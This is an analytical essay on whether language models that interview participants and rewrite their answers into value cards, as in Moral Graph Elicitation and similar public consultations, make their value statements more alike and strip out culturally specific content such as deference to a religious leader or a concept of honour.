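# Homogenization of participants' value statements when language models rewrite them

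## How a language model turns a participant's answer into a value statement

Some AI developers ask members of the public how their systems should behave, and use the answers to write rules for a model or to train it. Hundreds or thousands of people answer in free text. Reading and comparing their answers takes a lot of work, so organisers have begun to give part of it to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. The model may interview participants, write up what each one said, or summarise many answers in a few lines. Other people then read and judge the model's version.

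A value statement is a short text that records what a participant considers important. When one model writes these statements for many people, it may homogenize them, making them more alike than the people's own answers were. This probably matters most in cross-cultural consultations, where an organiser is least able to notice what is missing.

### Moral Graph Elicitation, step by step

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives an unusually detailed account of one such process, Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE). A chatbot interviews people, writes up their values as cards, and asks them which of two values is wiser in a given context. The trial had 500 participants from Prolific, an online panel, who matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes.

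A participant first picks one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. One is from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, another is from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework, and the third is about what weapons the January 6th rioters used. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 then asks the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

Most people answer with a rule, a goal or a slogan, and the chatbot tries to find the value behind it. Klingefjord and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in treating values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely instrumental. Someone looking for a restaurant where she can catch up with an old friend needs one that is open, but she values a place that allows some intimacy. The chatbot therefore steers the conversation toward actual choices. It can ask what the participant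 pays attention to when choosing by the value, or what good thing the rule protects. If that fails, it can ask for a story from the participant's life or about someone they admire. Each thing a person attends to when making a choice is an attentional policy, and the chatbot has instructions to check that the participant cares about it for its own sake.

The paper prints one interview in full. The participant began by talking about what Jesus would want and called abortion murder. Over several turns, she told the chatbot about a time at college when she thought she was pregnant, how scared she had been, and how her faith had matured since.

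Another prompt then has the model turn the attentional policies into a value card, which has a title, a one-sentence summary and the list of policies. Her card was titled "Religious Adherence", with the summary that ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs. She accepted it on the condition that it apply only to fellow Christians, but the transcript shows no second version of the card. Across the trial, 97% of participants got as far as receiving a card.

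The process then searches for duplicates. It keeps a pool of canonical cards, each of which can stand for several participants' cards once a model has judged that they express the same value. Software finds the canonical cards with the most similar attentional policies, using a numerical score, and a model decides whether any of them match the new card. Under the model's strict instructions, two cards match only if someone following one card's policies would attend to exactly the same things as someone following the other's, and each author would probably feel that the other's card fully captures what they care about. The cards must also have about the same level of detail, and the authors would have to see any remaining difference as an oversight. If the model finds a match, the participant sees the canonical card and says how well it fits. Otherwise, the new card joins the pool.

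The paper is not quite consistent about which card participants see. According to the main text, they edit their card until they are satisfied, but according to the appendix, when a new card matches a canonical one, the software shows them the canonical card instead. It is therefore unclear how many people saw the first write-up of their own answer and could correct it.

In the last task, participants compare values. The paper defines value A as wiser than value B in some context if a person who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there, because A clarifies what was important about B or balances it with something else. GPT-4 writes short first-person stories about people who move from one value to a wiser one. In one, a narrator who relied on discipline and routine gets absorbed in astronomy after a chat with a friend and concludes that curiosity works better. Each participant reads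 three stories close to their own card and says whether the character became wiser, or answers "not sure".

Where a majority says yes, the software draws a link from one card to the other. The cards and links form the moral graph, which in the trial had 85 values and 100 links. PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by the links that point to them, then ranks the values. A vote for curiosity over discipline therefore also counts in favour of any value that a majority chose over curiosity. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an account of the trial for general readers, reports that Republicans and Democrats expressed slightly different values but often agreed that some third value was wiser than either.

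A model asks the questions, writes the cards, decides which cards are the same, labels the contexts and writes the stories on which people vote. Participants contribute their side of the chat and a few judgements. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the stories are open to model bias and that the extent to which a convincing story can sway a vote still needs to be studied. They also say it is not yet known how the process would work in very different cultures, such as those of Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

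### What is on a value card

The paper illustrates the format with three cards for people who would all say that they value honesty. In shortened form:

| Title | Summary | Attentional policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemic Humility | Claim only as much as the evidence supports, and update readily | Doubts that come from the limits of one's methods; humility about the edges of one's understanding; the clarity of keeping fact apart from speculation; a sense of purpose in revising a belief |
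| Honest Exchange | Notice how one's words could mislead, and invite the other person's view | Precise phrasings; details that give the full picture; chances to admit what one does not know; openings for the other person to speak |
| Embodied Authenticity | Speak and act in line with one's authentic self, even when it is hard | Bodily sensations of openness or constriction; moments when words ring true or false inside; chances to speak from the heart; a settled feeling when words and deeds agree |

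The cards distinguish people whom the single word "honesty" would group together, so they show more differences between participants than one-word answers would. But they may well show fewer differences than the full text participants typed in fifteen minutes of chat, which is the comparison relevant to homogenization.

In a recorded talk on the method, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, the speaker tells the audience to ignore the title and description, which are "generated, not super important", and to look at the attentional policies. The speaker is right about how the software matches cards, but less clearly right about human readers, who see the title first. The paper's figure of the whole graph shows only titles.

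The policies also share a style. Each starts with a noun in capitals, and the nouns recur. "OPPORTUNITIES" begins a line on two of the three honesty cards and on "Igniting Curiosity", a card from the trial. None of the honesty cards mentions a particular relative, teacher, scripture or custom. The format allows such details, though, and the paper presents these cards as illustrations and does not say that they came from participants.

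### Where a model can change the wording

Suggestion tools let a model influence a participant's text while the participant is still typing. They offer the next few words, which the participant can accept, change or ignore. The finished text looks like the participant's own writing, and readers can't tell which words the model supplied.

MGE has no such tool, but its chatbot opens most of its turns by restating what it has understood, so the participant reads the model's phrasing before writing the next answer. In the printed interview, the chatbot asks whether consulting the Bible helps the participant feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She replies that it makes her more confident in her decisions and more aligned in her values. One exchange is weak evidence that the phrasing influenced her, and she may simply have agreed. The Meaning Alignment Institute,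 the non-profit behind MGE, is aware of the risk and describes the chatbot as double-checking that it is not "incepting values in people's minds".

A model rewrites a participant's text after the participant has finished answering, and the new text is used in place of the original, as when MGE makes a card out of a chat. The original still exists, so a researcher can compare the two. Some systems use earlier material that the participant never wrote as an answer. In the study *AI and My Values* (2026), a model drew value profiles from participants' casual conversations. It produced the profiles up to a day before the interview in which participants first saw them.

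Summaries condense many people's texts into fewer texts. One person's contribution can disappear because the summary had no room for it, even if nobody misreported it. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues, as its main point about AI in government, that each act of compression determines what remains visible to an institution. The canonical card is a borderline case because it looks like one person's statement but summarizes several people's statements.

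Typing suggestions, rewrites and summaries call for different evidence. To detect the effect of typing suggestions, an experimenter needs a second group of people who wrote without them, because no untouched original exists. To detect the effect of a rewrite, the experimenter needs only the same person's text before and after. For a summary, the experimenter checks which contributions survive and who made them. A finding about one of the three is at best weak evidence about the others.

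### What counts as homogenization

Homogenization means that texts by different people become more similar, regardless of how the quality of each text changes. It is a property of a set of texts, so nobody can detect it by inspecting a single value statement.

Suppose two people answer the question about the boy who will not do his homework. A mother would send for the boy's uncle, because in her family the father's elder brother settles such matters. A father would sit down with his son and find out what the computer gives him that school does not. If both get a card about patient, supportive guidance, their cards differ less than their answers did. The mother's card has lost culturally specific content, meaning the practices, duties, relationships, authorities and terms that a reader from another culture would not supply by default.

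Inaccuracy is a separate fault from homogenization. If the mother's card said that the uncle should punish the boy, it would misreport her but still be quite unlike the father's. Homogenization does no harm when two people who mean the same thing in different words get near-identical cards that are both correct.

Homogenization makes statements more alike, whichever of them changes. The mother's statement could move toward the father's, as it would if her card came out as a card about the boy's own choices while his stayed the same. The father's could also move toward hers, or the two could meet halfway. A shift toward one culture's norms has a particular direction, and it doesn't always make statements more alike, because a model could move both the same way and leave the gap between them as wide as before.

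Blandness is a loss of detail within a single text. People confuse blandness with homogeneity because bland texts tend to resemble one another, but five hundred vivid cards about sensations in the chest would be homogeneous without being bland.

Researchers who want a number for likeness often use embedding similarity, the kind of score that MGE uses to search for matching cards. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Training arranges the arrows so that texts with related meanings point in similar directions. The score for two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows a and b:

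cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. To measure homogenization, a researcher averages the score over all pairs of participants (124,750 pairs for 500 people), once for the original answers and once for the rewritten ones. If the average goes up, the texts have become more alike.

The similarity score doesn't show in what respect two texts have become more alike, which matters for value cards because they share a format. Suppose two answers have nothing in common, and their arrows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Their similarity is 0. If both then gain the same third component, such as the layout and phrasing of a card, they become (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Their similarity rises to 0.5, although everything that set the two answers apart is still there. Real embeddings are much messier, but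 some of any rise will still come from the shared format. A fair test would compare the model's cards with cards that people filled in themselves, or check by hand whether particular content survived. Klingefjord and colleagues use the score to find matches and to choose which stories to show, but they report no comparison of participants' first answers with the finished cards.

### Which processes were in use in 2025 and 2026

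MGE seems to have stayed a research method. In an undated list of its projects, the Meaning Alignment Institute says it is working on a large "synthetic" moral graph for training an open-source model. The word "synthetic" suggests that models would supply much of the content. In 2026, the institute's profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, still listed MGE as a research highlight.

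Large AI companies mostly collect opinions from many people and use a model to sort them. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four candidate replies to each of several contested prompts and explained their rankings, in their native language if they wished. OpenAI then tried two ways of turning those explanations into changes to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. In one, a model looked for disagreements between participants and the Spec, drafted changes and tested them. In the other, a researcher drafted the changes and a model checked whether the written explanations supported them. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to participants, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of public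 feedback.

*What 81,000 people want from AI* describes a much larger exercise, in which Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 80,508 users in 70 languages in December 2025. Claude then assigned each person's main hope to a single category and picked out representative quotations. Here too, the interviewer pressed for the hope behind the first answer, so a wish to automate e-mail could become a wish for time with family. Anthropic says that such interviews help shape how it builds Claude. In a separate survey, Anthropic asked nearly 52,000 Americans to choose their top three hopes from a list of 17 (Anthropic, 2026). A fixed list gives a model no answers to reword, but the list itself makes the answers more uniform.

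Governments use summarizing tools on consultations about other subjects. A review of 50 cases in 22 countries by the OECD and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, found that "sense-making", which includes summarizing contributions, is among the most widespread uses of AI in citizen participation, according to a press release in Vietnam Investment Review's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026). The UK Department for Transport has a tool in which several language models vote on the theme of each response. The project's report warns that a model may do worse on poor English or on "socio-culturally specific language", according to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*. These consultations collect opinions on subjects such as transport policy, so they bear on value statements only by analogy.

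None of these organisers mentions offering participants suggestions as they type, but participants may bring their own tools. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a study of model-led interviews with 46 people, three participants' main answers had passed through a language model before reaching the researchers. One participant had dictated the answers, one had sent a restatement in the second person, and one had sent summaries.

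## The case that rewriting replaces local values with Western and generic ones

Critics of model-written statements argue that when a model rewrites people's answers, it mostly drops whatever was rare in its training data, and that much of this rare material comes from outside the rich English-speaking countries. They say the model replaces it with common wording, which carries its own assumptions about what people value. A consultation could then attribute one culture's values to people from many cultures.

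*AI suggestions homogenize writing toward Western styles and diminish cultural nuances*, a 2025 paper by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, reports an experiment in which Indian participants' essays became more like Americans' when they used AI writing suggestions. The experiment did not test value statements. Findings like these contribute to a charge of cultural imperialism, meaning that one society's norms displace another's because the first society controls the means of expression, even if nobody intends it. The charge is more serious for a consultation than for an essay, because an organiser will read the text as evidence of what the participant's community cares about.

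### What critics think goes missing

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review research in linguistics, psychology and computer science in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*. They write that language models tend to narrow expression toward a "historically uneven" center, which reflects the norms of English-speaking, Global North and better-off people and is therefore not neutral. One comparison of college application essays in their review found that model-written essays disproportionately resembled those of affluent applicants and varied less within each group. Class matters as well as country, so an American participant's statement could lose content too.

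Chang (2026), in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, argues that a rewrite can look accurate and keep roughly the same facts while changing a text's kinship terms, politeness, dialect words, metaphors and ways of telling a story. Those features convey how the speaker relates to other people, and a check on the facts won't detect their loss. The paper's example is Hakka, a Chinese language that has been losing speakers in Taiwan over several generations.

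The mother in the homework example would send for her husband's elder brother. Chinese languages have separate words for a father's elder and younger brothers. If her card said that she values "involving a trusted relative", it would be accurate, but it would present the uncle as a source of support, when she described a duty to defer to him. The reader would not learn that he has the standing to settle the matter, or that overruling him might be rude.

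Chang's paper contains no measurements and offers eight propositions for others to test. It draws on experiments in which rewriting kept core content but reduced variation in style, though none of them involved Hakka. Chang accepts that standard wording can be useful and that people sometimes ask for it, but objects to changes that nobody requested. This objection seems to apply to value elicitation, where the organiser requests the rewrite and the participant usually just receives it.

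### How the loss would come about

The proposed mechanism starts with uneven training data. Some languages have far more digital text than others, and Chang adds that even a large collection in one language may consist mostly of standardized writing, institutional documents or a single dialect. Sourati and colleagues cite several studies in which models' own answers leaned toward the assumptions of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. This tendency is probably the best-supported part of the mechanism, but it concerns what models write by default. A model rewriting someone's answer also has that answer to work from.

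The next step is prediction, in which a language model gives each possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability based on the text so far, and software picks from the likely ones. If the software picked words exactly in proportion to their probabilities, a rare phrasing would still appear about as often as it does in the training data, so prediction alone would reproduce the imbalance in that data without making it worse. Rare phrasings become rarer only if something else suppresses them, such as a setting that excludes unlikely words, or more training. Sourati and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they argue that prediction favours common continuations and smooths over outliers.

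Preference tuning is training of that kind. Developers collect ratings of a model's outputs from people or other models, and train the model toward outputs that rate highly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to favour familiar text. They checked this in a public set of ratings, using 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. Raters still tended to find the more typical response more helpful. The estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. (A base model has been trained only to predict text.) Familiar text may also be clearer, so part of α could reflect a preference for clarity, which the correctness score doesn't measure.

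*Verbalized Sampling* then derives what such a bias does to a model that developers tune on the ratings. In the ideal case,

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × exp(merit / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Here β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the tuned model close to the original, and merit is how good the response really is. If several responses have equal merit, the last factor is the same for all of them, so their new probabilities are proportional to the old ones raised to a power greater than 1. This shifts probability from the less likely responses to the more likely ones.

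Suppose a model could put any of three phrasings on the mother's card, and raters would think them equally good. The phrasings' old probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When α equals β, γ is 2, so we square each probability to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, then divide each result by their total, 0.38. The last column shows a stronger bias.

| Phrasing | Before tuning | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
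| Patient, supportive guidance | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Respect within the family | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| The father's elder brother decides | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

If the model writes cards for two participants using these probabilities, the chance that both get the same phrasing is 38% before tuning, 50% when γ is 2 and 76% when γ is 4. This homogenization happens even though every rater judged in good faith and no phrasing was better than another. These values of γ are illustrative. The real value depends on β, which differs between training runs, so the measured α doesn't determine how strong the effect is in any particular product.

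Typicality bias favours whatever phrasing was already most common, whether or not it is Western. A model trained mostly on text from Hakka villages would push everyone toward the phrasing used there. Typicality bias can therefore explain why statements become generic, but any pull toward Western values must come from something else, most obviously the training data. Critics often conflate the two claims, but the evidence that rewriting makes statements generic is stronger than the evidence that it makes them Western.

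It is also unclear how much of the narrowing comes from preference tuning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed an open model, Olmo 3, through its training. They had each version answer every prompt 16 times and used distances between embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. One line of models lost 62% of the base model's variety while learning from example answers, and only another 4% in the preference tuning that followed. A second line, trained on more varied examples, lost 38% in the first stage and 23% in preference tuning. On a set of prompts about contested values, the first line lost 78%. Its examples came from just two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues think this caused the loss. Preference tuning thus seems to be one of several ways a model can become narrow.

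They also found that vocabulary stayed as varied as before, or became more varied, even as the meanings converged. An organiser looking for the problem could therefore miss it, because value cards can be worded differently and still make much the same point.

Karouzos and colleagues compared repeated answers to one prompt, which still differs from value elicitation, where the model gets a different prompt for each participant. They cite earlier work by Kirk and colleagues, who found that tuning on human feedback also reduces variety across different prompts, which is closer to what happens in a consultation.

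If models do the rating, the narrowing might compound, because a tuned model could learn to prefer predictable text and reward it in the next model. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two families of small open models and mostly didn't find it. Training made the models' short stories more predictable, by 7 to 9% in one family and about 24% in the other. But when the same models judged which of two stories was better, training raised their preference for the more predictable one by less than a percentage point. The data can't rule out a rise of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. This counts against a compounding effect through model raters but doesn't address human raters.

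The last step is the use of English as the working language. Participants who answer in a second language may leave out what they can't easily say in it, and a model that translates their answers may leave out what is hard to say in English. For example, "uncle" doesn't distinguish a parent's older brother from a younger one, so that difference is lost before any rewriting starts. Chang hypothesizes that people will switch to Mandarin or English when a tool works badly in Hakka, but applying this to value statements is an inference. Participants also don't always have to use English, since OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted answers in other languages. English can't be the whole problem either, because Sourati and colleagues report that translating a prompt into a group's language often fails to bring a model's answers in line with that group's opinions.

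Sourati and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which people pick up a model's phrasing and use it in their own writing, which then trains the next model. This loop could be unusually short in value elicitation. If a developer trained a model on value cards and used it to run the next consultation, the loop would not depend on people changing how they write. This is a guess about future practice.

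### Models' own moral language

If models have narrow defaults, this should show when they talk about morality without a participant's text in front of them.

Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations*, studied single words using a word-association test, in which a person sees a cue, such as "church", and gives the first words that come to mind. They had answers from 100 people for each of about 12,000 cues, and gave each cue to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B 100 times with the same instructions. They increased the randomness of the model's output until its answers were as close as possible to people's in variety.

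For moral cues, Llama's most frequent answer was almost always one that people also gave. Agreement fell to just under 80% across its ten most frequent answers. Llama's answers were also more abstract than people's. For the 50 most negative words related to fairness, 24% of people's associations named things one can see, touch or do, compared with 12% of Llama's. For authority, the figures were 29% and 16%. People associated "prejudice" with "race" and "black", and Llama with "stereotypes" and "biases". People's associations with "church" included "stone" and "school", while Llama's included "altar" and "baptism".

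Critics would expect this drift to abstraction, and it matters for value statements because culturally specific content tends to be concrete, such as a mention of a particular uncle rather than "family support". But the study tested one small model, and its human participants were English speakers, mainly from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. It therefore can't show a shift toward Western wording. If anything, the gap it found between the model and these participants suggests that the model's generic wording isn't quite what Westerners say either.

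Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared whole arguments by people and language models. They took 1,618 dilemmas and the replies to them from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Ten models judged the same dilemmas and gave reasons, as many times as there were human replies. The researchers then sorted the values in the human and model reasons into 60 types.

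The ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values were on both lists, so the models' most common values were nearly the same as people's but took up a much larger share of mentions. Autonomy was first on both lists, with 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The gap was smaller in how evenly each group spread its mentions within a dilemma, with models at 0.46 and people at 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfectly even.

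The models exaggerated a preference for autonomy that the forum's users already had. The forum is in English, and Russo and colleagues say that it probably reflects Anglo-American norms. Autonomy therefore looks like the Western value that critics warn about, but only replies from elsewhere could show whether models put it first when the local population doesn't.

The design may also overstate the gap. The Reddit users replied to the original posts, but the models read abstracted retellings, which GPT-4o-mini had written so that the models wouldn't recognise the forum. The researchers checked that readers of both versions could answer questions about the main facts. If the retellings lost smaller details, as Chang would predict, the models had less information to respond to than people did.

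### Whether a participant's own words override the defaults

The main objection to the critics' case is that a model writing a value card has the participant's answer in its prompt, whereas both comparisons measured models' output when no one had specified any values. The probabilities in the formula depend on the prompt. If the mother talks at length about her husband's elder brother, the probability of the phrasing that mentions him may rise from 0.2 to 0.9, with 0.05 for each of the others. Squaring then raises it to 0.99, so tuning favours this phrasing once her answer has made it likely, even though tuning generally makes rare phrasings rarer.

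Russo and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they gave models short profiles of values to weigh, drawn from what people had said about similar dilemmas, the share of the top ten values fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. The average gap between the models' verdicts and people's fell from 22 percentage points to 8. Prompts that only gave the model an age and a gender to play did no better than plain prompts. So the models responded to information about values but little to demographic labels, and a participant's answer is much more like a list of values than a demographic label.

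This also limits the critics' best reply, which is Sourati and colleagues' point that models told to speak for a group often give the group's average view or an outsider's stereotype of it. That is a good reason not to let a model guess what a Nigerian participant values, but a weaker reason to think that the model will ignore what she has just typed.

However, the objection depends on how much she typed. If a short or vague answer raises the elder-brother phrasing only to 0.3, with the generic phrasing at 0.4 and the other at 0.3, squaring brings it back down to 0.26. On this account, people lose most when they write little, write in a second language, or leave out what everyone at home already knows. An organiser could check this by comparing losses across answers of different lengths.

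The objection also does not apply to a canonical card that a model wrote from someone else's answer. The participant's words helped select that card but did not affect how it was written.

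## The case that rewriting helps participants say what they value

Defenders of rewriting argue that a participant's first answer is often a poor record of what that person values, so a model that preserved it, as critics want, would preserve the wrong thing. They also argue that many people would say little or nothing without a model's help. Either argument could hold without the other. For example, a model might never uncover anyone's deeper reasons and still be useful to people who would otherwise stay silent.

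### Why a first answer may not be a value

Klingefjord and colleagues begin by criticizing Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project in which members of the public submitted and voted on principles for Anthropic's chatbot. The statements that won support included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". People who voted for the first might have wanted jokes or just a less stiff manner, and the vote doesn't show which. An organiser learns little from these statements, even though they were kept as participants typed them.

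Slogans are hard to interpret because people can repeat them out of loyalty to a group as easily as out of conviction. Someone might argue for organisations without hierarchies because she wants people without power to be heard, because she thinks large hierarchies are inefficient, or just because her friends say the same. The slogan is the same in each case, so Klingefjord and colleagues have the chatbot ask participants about choices they have made.

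Participants' verbatim statements are also homogeneous when they consist of slogans. If two hundred people type "my body, my choice", good questioning could only make their statements less alike.

The Meaning Alignment Institute also claims that the value beneath a slogan is usually "more universal" than the slogan. It suggests that beneath "Her body, her choice" may be an acknowledgement that people have to live with their decisions. Its other example is a World Values Survey question about whether we depend too much on science and not enough on faith. People around the world disagree on the answer, but the survey doesn't cover what faith or science protects in their lives. The institute thinks respondents might agree much more on their reasons than on their answers.

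On this view, rewriting is meant to remove slogans. If people differ mainly in their slogans, accurate statements of their values should be more alike than their first answers, and some of what critics count as homogenization would reflect values the participants already shared. Similarity alone therefore can't settle the dispute, because it would also rise if the model had written generic text.

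The US trial doesn't separate these explanations. Of the 71 possible links between values that had enough votes, the institute dropped only two for disagreement among participants about which value was wiser. But participants were judging model-written cards with the help of model-written stories. In another check, participants saw cards from their own scenario mixed with cards from the other two, and picked those they thought wise to apply. They chose cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3%. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalize, but generic cards would give the same result. The software had also selected cards similar to the participant's own value, which may have evened out the two rates.

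People also agree more readily when the wording is vague. Most people can accept that a frightened girl should have wise people to turn to, but they disagree about who counts as wise. Klingefjord and colleagues themselves say that an alignment target should avoid values that bridge differences by being "nebulous, ambiguous, or vapid".

### Taylor's account of values

MGE defines values as criteria of choice that are not merely instrumental. This definition comes from Charles Taylor's 1977 essay *What Is Human Agency?* Taylor argued that people weigh their desires by strength but also judge some to be worthier than others, in terms such as noble and base.

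A woman might think it would be cowardly not to tell a friend something he won't want to hear. She is judging what sort of person she would be if she kept quiet. Courage is a value for her because she wants to live by it whether or not it gets her anything else. Klingefjord and colleagues add that such values are harder to fake than slogans, since a person has to live by a value to learn what to look for.

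Nothing in this definition requires a value to be widely shared or acceptable to outsiders.

A person's sense of what matters is often only partly formed, and Taylor also argues in the same essay that putting it into words partly shapes it. This complicates the idea of uncovering a value that was there all along. Someone who used to call her restlessness ingratitude and comes to call it ambition will probably feel differently about it. Taylor still holds that some descriptions are better than others, because some distort and people can deceive themselves.

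If articulation always changes a value somewhat, defenders of rewriting can argue that the first wording has no special claim to be the true one, and that a participant may reasonably prefer what she arrives at after fifteen minutes of thought. Critics can reply that whoever supplies the words helps to make the value, and in MGE one model supplies words to everyone. Taylor later argued, in *Sources of the Self*, that people work out what matters to them in conversation with others, using a language they share with a community. Five hundred people may draw on fewer such languages when they all talk to GPT-4 than when they each talk to their own relatives and friends.

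A little evidence suggests that an interviewer can change people's answers by asking questions, without adding facts. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), who argue in *Position* that AI should support public deliberation, describe an experiment from a 2025 working paper by Enríquez. A chatbot asked people to set out arguments for their political positions and gave them no outside information. Participants became less extreme and felt no less in control than people in the other conditions. The experiment measured political positions, so its bearing on value statements is indirect.

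### The local religious leader and the wise mentor

In the institute's best example, a participant says that a Christian girl considering an abortion should "talk to the local religious leader". The institute calls this more of a rule than a value and looks for the reason behind it. It suggests that "maybe" the participant thinks the girl should have wise mentors, real people who can advise her well.

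In a similar example, Klingefjord and colleagues set the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" beside two criteria for ChatGPT's reply. One is whether it can help the girl find wiser, more experienced people in her life who can help her get perspective. The other is whether it can help her see her life through the eyes of someone older. Both criteria came from real participants, but they don't say that those participants began with the rule, so the pairing illustrates how a translation might go rather than recording an actual one.

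For some participants the translation would be right. Others could say the same words for different reasons:

| Why a participant might say it | Would another wise adviser do? | What a card would have to keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The leader has counselled many people in trouble | Yes | His experience and judgement |
| His office entitles him to decide such questions | No | His authority, and the duty to accept his decision |
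| Going to him is part of belonging to the congregation | Probably not | The girl's tie to her community |
| Everyone the participant knows says so | Unclear | Nothing yet, until another question turns up a reason |

"Wise mentors" preserves the value in the first row but not in the second. The leader's authority there doesn't depend on his wisdom, just as a court's ruling binds people even when the judge is mediocre. A participant could think the girl's aunt is wiser than the leader and still believe the girl must go to him.

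Taylor's definition doesn't justify the loss. Deference to a religious authority can be a criterion of choice, and a believer can cherish it for its own sake. "Wise mentors" arguably fits the definition less well, because the paper's wording presents mentors as a means of helping the girl get perspective.

The problem seems to lie in how the chatbot asks. When a participant offers a rule, one of its strategies is to ask what good thing the rule enables, which assumes that the rule serves something else. A participant who thinks obedience is itself the good may still offer a further reason, just to be helpful. The card would then record that reason, though she would defer to the leader without it. A better question would be whether a wise person with no religious office would do as well as the leader. None of the four interview strategies listed in the paper includes this question.

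Defenders could answer that a card has to be general, because ChatGPT talks to people of many faiths and a card that names one village priest wouldn't help it respond to them. That is a good reason to remove the priest's name, but not to remove the reference to his authority. A card could direct ChatGPT to the religious authority whom the user recognises as entitled to decide. This would work equally well for a Catholic or a Muslim and keep what the participant meant.

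### Thick concepts

The same difficulty arises for single words. Philosophers call "good" and "wrong" thin concepts because they evaluate an action while conveying little about what it was like. "Cruel", "loyal" and "honour" are thick concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, applying one seems to involve both evaluation and non-evaluative description. For example, calling an action dishonourable condemns it and also conveys roughly what kind of action it was.

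Philosophers disagree about whether the description and the evaluation in a word like "honour" can be separated. Separabilists think they can, and that "dishonourable" means something like "bad, in such-and-such a way". If they are right, a model could in principle replace "honour" with a neutral description plus approval and lose nothing. Inseparabilists, perhaps the best known of whom is John McDowell, think no neutral description will pick out the same cases. On their view, an outsider would have to see why honour matters to the people who use the word before she could apply it to a new case as they do.

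A participant who says the girl should consider her family's honour might get a card about "how the choice affects the family's reputation". But a family can lose its reputation to a false rumour and keep its honour, or act dishonourably without anyone finding out. The card would guide a reader correctly in many cases but wrongly in these. A separabilist may be right that a longer paraphrase would get these cases right, but a value card has little room for one, so it could lose part of the meaning on either view.

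Some philosophers also think that thick concepts guide action in their own way, so that "don't do what is disloyal" gives a person a different kind of reason from "don't do what is wrong". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* notes that this position is easiest to defend if a thick concept's descriptive and evaluative parts are inseparable. If the position is right, a card could list the right features of a situation and still leave out why the participant acts on them.

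Bernard Williams, who did much to bring thick concepts into ethics, argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge. People who live with a thick concept can know that an action is, say, dishonourable. Once they step back and ask whether honour is a good way to judge people at all, they may lose the concept and the knowledge it gave them. An interviewer who asks participants what honour is really for invites them to step back in this way.

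That isn't always regrettable. Codes of honour have done great harm, especially to women, and some participants may be glad to find that what they care about is their family's welfare. MGE also needs strangers to compare cards, which is hard if a card uses a concept they don't share. These are good reasons to ask the question, but they don't justify writing "reputation" on the card of someone who has heard the question and still means honour.

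### How the authors would probably reply

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which all three of MGE's authors co-wrote with many others, contains ideas that could be used in a reply. It proposes "thick models of value", structured ways of representing values and norms that can distinguish lasting values from passing wants and take social context into account. The name comes partly from thick concepts.

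Their central claim is that such a model constrains the form of a value but not its content, as a grammar constrains sentences but not what people say. A card about deference to a religious leader would then be as well formed as one about mentors. The US trial did produce a card called "Religious Adherence", so the format can express at least some religious content.

Edelman and colleagues share some of the critics' concerns. They object that economic models of preference leave out choices people make by asking what their social role requires. They say that bowing to someone is a way of showing respect, and that explaining it by its benefits misdescribes it. Deferring to a religious leader seems similar. A card that presents this deference as a way to get good advice misdescribes it in the same way, by explaining it through its benefits.

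Yet their own account of the trial does something similar. It reports that people who wanted a reply like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" paid attention, on reflection, to opportunities to consult "trusted mentors with more life experience" and to ways for the girl to connect her choice to her "personal relationship with faith and conscience". Neither phrase retains the authority of scripture, and the second fits some kinds of Protestantism better than traditions that stress the authority of a church.

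One possible reply is that the leader's authority belongs in a separate record. The MGE paper distinguishes values from norms, which are rules or expectations that a community shares, and suggests tying norms to what the community practises. This is probably the most promising reply, but MGE as run in the study has no such record, so a participant's norm is lost unless it fits on a value card.

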